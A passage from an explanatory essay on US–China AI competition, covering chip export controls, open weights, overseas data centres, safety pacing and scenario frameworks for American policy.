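American and Chinese officials tend to discuss which country's values the rest of the world will receive, but many people in the countries that import AI would prefer neither. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, began building its SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. It complained that existing models were strongly biased in their cultural values, political beliefs and social attitudes because so much of their training text came from rich Western societies. The Kenyan researchers who want African governments to build their own systems have similar reasons, as do the developers of Sunflower and MORENA. Language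 is also a practical concern, because a model that can't understand Acholi is of little use to an Acholi speaker, whatever its political leanings.

Local models can differ considerably from others. In Buyl's comparison, the models from the Arab world differed most from the rest. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, was also an outlier when it answered in French and Spanish.

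Few countries can afford to train a model from scratch. Later versions of Singapore's SEA-LION build on foreign models, including Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, so Singapore has to correct for the foreign values built into them. This is easier with an open-weight model than a closed one, because the customer can retrain it as much as it likes. An exporter that wants these customers may do better by letting them set the values. CNAS advises the United States to offer alternatives that are compatible with democracy and don't needlessly restrict other countries' choices.

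Governments and their citizens may also want different things from a national model. Developers usually build one by training it on more local text. Where the state controls the press, much of that text will praise the state, and the results from 37 countries suggest that a model will learn to do the same. If Belmar's government owned the newspapers, a model trained on them might handle Belmar's languages and customs far better than any Corvian model, but be less likely to discuss the government's failures.

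## Where the aims help and hinder each other

A country can try to build transformative AI first, supply the world and use AI widely at home at the same time. Up to a point, each aim makes the others easier. Suppose Avaria stopped guarding its system and put it on sale. Foreign companies would pay to use it, and the developer could spend the money on chips to train the next model. Avaria's own businesses would grow richer, and their taxes could pay for power stations and universities. American Global Strategies accordingly treats innovation and global adoption as efforts that must happen together.

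Money already gives the American companies a large advantage. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, Chan told Congress, while Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI across three years. On average, each of the four would spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. But AI customers don't yet pay for most of this. OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 was about $20 billion, and the biggest spenders rely heavily on older businesses such as advertising and online shopping. This spending continues partly because investors expect the customers to come later.

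The aims also compete for chips, because a chip running a model for customers cannot train the next one at the same time. Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, complained in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. Governments face similar conflicts when they decide whether to sell chips to a rival, whether to encourage open-weight models, where to allow large data centres, and whether to slow down for safety.

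### Selling advanced chips to China

The case for selling chips to China is that it makes Chinese buyers dependent on Nvidia. A Chinese engineer who works with Nvidia's chips writes programs in CUDA, which gives her employer a reason to buy from Nvidia again. If Nvidia can't sell to her employer, she learns to program Huawei's chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). His opponents wanted to deny Chinese laboratories computing power because they think it determines the pace of progress.

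Washington has changed its policy on selling AI chips to China several times. It restricted sales in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that in April 2025 the Trump administration halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the limits, and reversed the decision three months later. After meeting Xi later that year, Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip, though a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell. The chips would pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

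In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, stopped refusing H200 licences by default and began judging each application separately. Exporters had to show that a sale would not leave American customers short of chips, that the buyer had screening procedures, and that the chips had been independently tested in the United States. By May the bureau had approved the sale of more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies had applied to sell, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the American defence department lists as Chinese military companies.

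Few of these chips arrived quickly. The records, dated 11 May, list the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped". *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached China. Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's family in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026). If an H200 costs about $30,000, that would buy some 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

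The sales stopped in November. Huang resigned that month amid allegations involving him and a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a consensus was growing in Congress for limits on chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

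Congress may write part of the policy into law. In July, lawmakers moved to put three chip measures into the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that leaders needed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The ban would not settle the argument about the older H200.

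The November change resulted largely from a scandal, so it is weak evidence of which side was right. China's chip market provides better evidence. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of it before 2023, by Chan's figures, and Chinese chips had 41 percent in 2025. Chan thinks the controls pushed Chinese laboratories to work with the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon, and might eventually produce an AI industry that needs no American technology. American Global Strategies goes further and calls attempts to slow China counterproductive.

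But China already wanted its own chips. In 2014, eight years before the main American export controls, it set out to lead every major part of the chip industry by 2030. In 2025 it discouraged its companies from buying the H20 even when Washington allowed the sale. Huawei is also making its chips more compatible with CUDA, so Chinese engineers' habits may not tie them to Nvidia for long. And sales would give Washington leverage only over China's next purchase. The dependence argument is much stronger for Kenya, which has no equivalent of Huawei.

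Opponents of the sales can point to the Chinese laboratories that blamed delays on a shortage of chips. They can also point out that if Nvidia and AMD had delivered every approved chip, China would have received more than four times as many advanced chips as Huawei reportedly made in 2025. Still, Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier despite the controls.

Chan expects export controls to slow China's AI in the near term and perhaps speed up its chip industry in the longer term. If so, supporters and opponents of the controls may both be right, but about different years. Someone who agrees with Amodei that the next few years are critical has reason to withhold the chips, even if that makes Huawei stronger in 2035. A stronger Huawei is more of a concern for someone who expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did.

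### Publishing the weights

Publishing a model's weights wins users but brings in little money directly, and it also helps rivals. American companies have built large open models on Chinese ones, and by 2024 researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one of Meta's early Llama models into a chatbot for military use.

How much a release helps rivals depends on what they already have. Suppose Avaria's best model is six months ahead of Corvia's. Publishing it would let Corvia catch up immediately, but Corvia would gain little from the model Avaria built six months ago, because it already has one as good. That older model could still win over Corvia's customers. An American company could therefore compete with Qwen and Kimi without publishing anything much better than Kimi K3.1 Pro. It would keep its technical lead but lose revenue from customers content with a model three months behind.

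This works less well for dangerous skills. Chinese models trail American ones by more in hacking than in designing web pages, so an American model that matched Kimi overall might still be far better at breaking into networks. Anyone who downloaded it could try to strip out its safeguards. A company could try to leave such skills out of the version it publishes, if it knows how.

Washington has mostly left the choice to companies. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put export controls on the weights of certain models. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and formally removed the controls on weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The order against Fable 5 suggests that officials could still restrict a model they considered dangerous.

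### Building data centres abroad

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would need about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Emirates would get computing power and a closer tie to Washington. American companies would get electricity and money, which can be hard to find quickly at home. Sullivan and Feldman write in "Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026) that some American laboratories would prefer to do large training runs overseas, where energy is cheaper and rules are looser.

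A country that hosts a supplier's data centres controls the land, the power lines and the police, so in a dispute it could switch the machines off or seize them. Hirschman argued that a country gains power over its trading partners by being able to interrupt trade, and here the host has that power over the supplier. The weights of a frontier model could also be stolen, since they probably fit on a handful of hard drives. Foreign customers such as hospitals in Abu Dhabi don't need a model that is still in training, so a company can reduce the risk by training its newest model at home and running older ones in foreign data centres.

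Chinese companies can also use American chips abroad without bringing them into China. A laboratory in Beijing can rent a thousand processors in Malaysia and use them over the internet. Under the American rule that took effect on 19 November, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, or they risk future export restrictions.

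A Malaysian operator may therefore have to choose between its Chinese customers and its next shipment from Nvidia. If it chooses the shipment, the United States keeps a partner and denies China some computing power. If it decides American chips come with too many conditions, Huawei may gain a customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) both announces the restriction and describes the United States as "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology".

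### Slowing down for safety

In November 2026 Amodei outlined a law for frontier laboratories. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause, and said in September that any slowdown should use up no more than the American lead over China.

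By Raschka's measure that lead was about three months in December. A 90-day wait would not use up all of it, because researchers could keep working with the older model. Suppose the older model makes research twice as fast as people could manage alone, and the new one would make it three times as fast. In 90 days the laboratory would do 180 days' worth of unaided research instead of 270. With the new model it could make up the missing 90 days' worth in 30 days, so the wait would set the laboratory back by one month.

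If the new model would make research ten times as fast, the same wait would set a laboratory back 72 days. A laboratory following the proposal would therefore lose the least time when AI improves gradually and the most during an intelligence explosion, when a mistake would also be most dangerous. The loss recurs with each much stronger model, so a laboratory that built three in a year and lost a month each time would lose three months.

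China might bear some of the loss too, since its laboratories that rely on distillation would have fewer new models to copy. Pacing may also help American companies sell abroad if foreign governments prefer suppliers whose models have passed outside tests, though a long delay would give competitors time to sign up customers.

The United States would give up less of its lead if China slowed down too. The Center for American Progress (2026), a liberal American think tank, urged the two governments to use talks planned for late September to discuss the risk of people losing control of the most advanced models. It acknowledged how little the two governments trust each other. Each would need a way to check that the other had slowed down.

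### Eight possible worlds

People often disagree about these policies because they expect different futures. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the government, propose three questions to bring such assumptions into the open:

1. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or will it stay "bounded and jagged", meaning that it levels off for a while and remains much better at some tasks than others?
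2. Will rivals find it easy or hard to copy a breakthrough?
3. Is China racing to the frontier, or is it putting its effort into using AI and copying American advances?

With two answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds.

| World | Where AI is heading | Catching up | Is China racing? | Main American task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Yes | Reach the frontier first and secure it |
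| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | No | Manage a large lead and win others' trust |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Yes | Race, but build defences against AI that will spread anyway |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | No | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Yes | Keep innovating and get AI into wide use early |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | No | Use a comfortable lead for prosperity and safety |
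| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Yes | Win the contest for adoption abroad |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

China is racing in both World One and World Seven, but the right policies for the two are nearly opposite. In World One, whoever gets superintelligence first may keep an advantage for a long time. Selling China 80,000 good chips would help the only rival that could still win, for revenue that would hardly matter. Sullivan and Feldman would restrict chips as tightly as officials could enforce, and suggest the government might have to consider a second Manhattan Project.

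In World Seven, China can soon copy whatever American laboratories build, and no model is good enough to settle the contest, so keeping weights secret achieves little. Publishing safe versions could get them running in a hundred countries before the Chinese equivalents arrive.

| Decision | World One | World Seven |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for China | Restrict them as tightly as possible | Restrictions help less, and could even backfire |
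| Model weights | Guard them against theft | Publish or widely license safe versions |
| Data centres | Harden them against theft and sabotage | Help companies build them around the world |
| Pace | Seek an agreement with China to slow down, though it might not hold | Innovate at least as fast as China |

Many people who disagree about American policy are really disagreeing about which of these two worlds we live in. The evidence so far fits neither very well. METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic makes superintelligence somewhat more likely, while China's lag of about three months suggests that catching up is fairly easy. Together they point towards World Three or World Four. If China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman recommend that the United States stay at the frontier while preparing its power stations, hospitals and armed forces for rivals with equally good AI.

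In World Three, the usefulness of chip controls depends on how China catches up. They would be nearly useless if China could do it with its own chips, but they can still slow it down if it relies on distillation and theft. The November delays at Chinese laboratories suggest that the controls do have some effect.

Sullivan and Feldman suggest that officials choose the most likely world and then test each policy against the others, especially those in which a mistake would be worst. Suppose that by selling a batch of chips, the United States would gain one point of advantage in World Seven but lose ten in World One. If those were the only two possible worlds, selling would be a mistake whenever World One was more than about 9 percent likely.

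They also favour policies that a government can reverse, and the four decisions differ a good deal in how reversible they are. Officials can cancel an export licence, but they can't get back a chip that has reached Shanghai. Nobody can recall published weights. A data centre built abroad can be used for different customers, but it can't be moved. A government can end a pause within a day, although it can't recover the lost weeks.

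The three questions are less separate than the table makes them look. Export controls affect how hard it is to catch up, and China's decision to race depends on whether its leaders think superintelligence is near. Sullivan and Feldman admit both points. None of the questions covers whether people could control a superintelligence, which is a more serious gap. Sullivan and Feldman discuss the danger within several worlds, and suggest that a later version might separate beneficial from dangerous superintelligence. Anyone who holds the extinction doctrine would ask about control first, because if people couldn't control a superintelligence, building one first in World One would be a disaster for the winner too.

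### Is China racing for superintelligence?

The answer to this question matters most for pacing. Sullivan and Feldman think the United States could comfortably slow down on its own in World Two, where China is not racing and can't easily catch up. In World One, slowing down might give China the lead.

Chan is among those who doubt that China is racing for superintelligence. In a March article for Brookings, he argued that Chinese companies are racing in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. He told Congress the next month that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will improve many industries, not AGI. The government's spending partly supports his view. Robots and other physical uses of AI are a main target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 to emphasise self-reliance and practical applications.

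Some Americans had reasons to describe a race anyway. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, warned about China while pressing for a bigger Pentagon AI budget, and won lucrative contracts. Their financial interest is a good reason to check the claim that there is a race, but it doesn't make the claim false.

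The leaders of some Chinese laboratories talk as if they were racing. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company was aiming for AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a beginning and described three stages on the way to superintelligence, in the last of which AI improves itself. Such statements help to attract investors and researchers, so they are weak evidence of what a company is doing. Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger evidence, because a laboratory that gets within about three months of the frontier is presumably trying to reach it.

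It is hard to tell whether China's other priorities are a choice or a result of having too few chips. Chinese laboratories work hard on efficiency. Many of their models, for instance, activate only some of their parameters for each token, or store parameters less precisely to save memory. Chan says the laboratories do this "largely out of necessity". He also compares China's drive to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project. If that drive succeeds, the same laboratories could use the chips for much larger training runs.

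China's intentions complicate the dispute over chip sales. If China does not want to race for transformative AI, selling it more chips does less harm, because many will go to factories and customer service. If it wants to race but lacks the chips, selling them could start the race that the seller hoped to avoid.

Most likely, several Chinese laboratories are racing toward transformative AI with the chips they can get, while their government cares more about factories and self-reliance. The government's priorities could change quickly. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence, and it might start sooner if its leaders saw American laboratories getting close. If Beijing concentrated the country's best chips in one or two laboratories, that would be a clear sign that it had started racing.

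### Five races at once

Kahl and Mitre think the United States has to compete in several races, whatever China intends. They call the American lead in innovation fragile, with Chinese models only months behind, and think the country is in a worse position in the other four races. They expect that as good models become easier to get, victory will depend on who uses them best.

| Race | What holds the United States back | What Kahl and Mitre propose |
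|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Theft, and possible cuts to research funding | Energy, talent and chips for laboratories, with better security and strict export controls |
| Armed forces and intelligence | Slow procurement and late access to new models | Joint development of applications with AI companies |
| The economy | Weakness in manufacturing, and fear of unemployment | Tax credits and grants for AI in industry, and retraining for workers |
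| The world's AI infrastructure | Companies' preference for rich customers | Public and private finance for projects in poorer countries |
| The race to the bottom | The temptation to neglect safety | Crisis simulations and narrow cooperation with China |

Their case is strongest for things that help in several races. A new power station can supply a training run or a robot factory. Engineers who understand AI are useful to a laboratory, an army and a hospital. Sullivan and Feldman likewise say that computing power, energy, talent and manufacturing would be needed in most of their eight worlds. A government that is unsure which race matters most can invest in these first.

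The aims compete for limited money, chips and political attention. Money may be the least serious of these constraints, because private companies already pay for most frontier AI development and the government can spend its own funds on what they neglect, such as community colleges, safety research and data centres in poor countries. A large reserve for the American AI Exports Program would still leave less for the rest.

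Chips are harder to share, because the same ten thousand chips can't train a model in Texas, serve a ministry in Nairobi and be sold to Alibaba at the same time. The January licensing rules required exporters to show that sales to China would not leave American customers short, which suggests that supply is limited.

Political attention may be the scarcest resource. The Commerce Department has to both promote American AI abroad and restrict it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. His bureau's announcement of the November restrictions stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Kahl and Mitre's list does not settle which race should give way in such cases, and if a president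 refuses to choose, whichever department is stronger at the time will decide.
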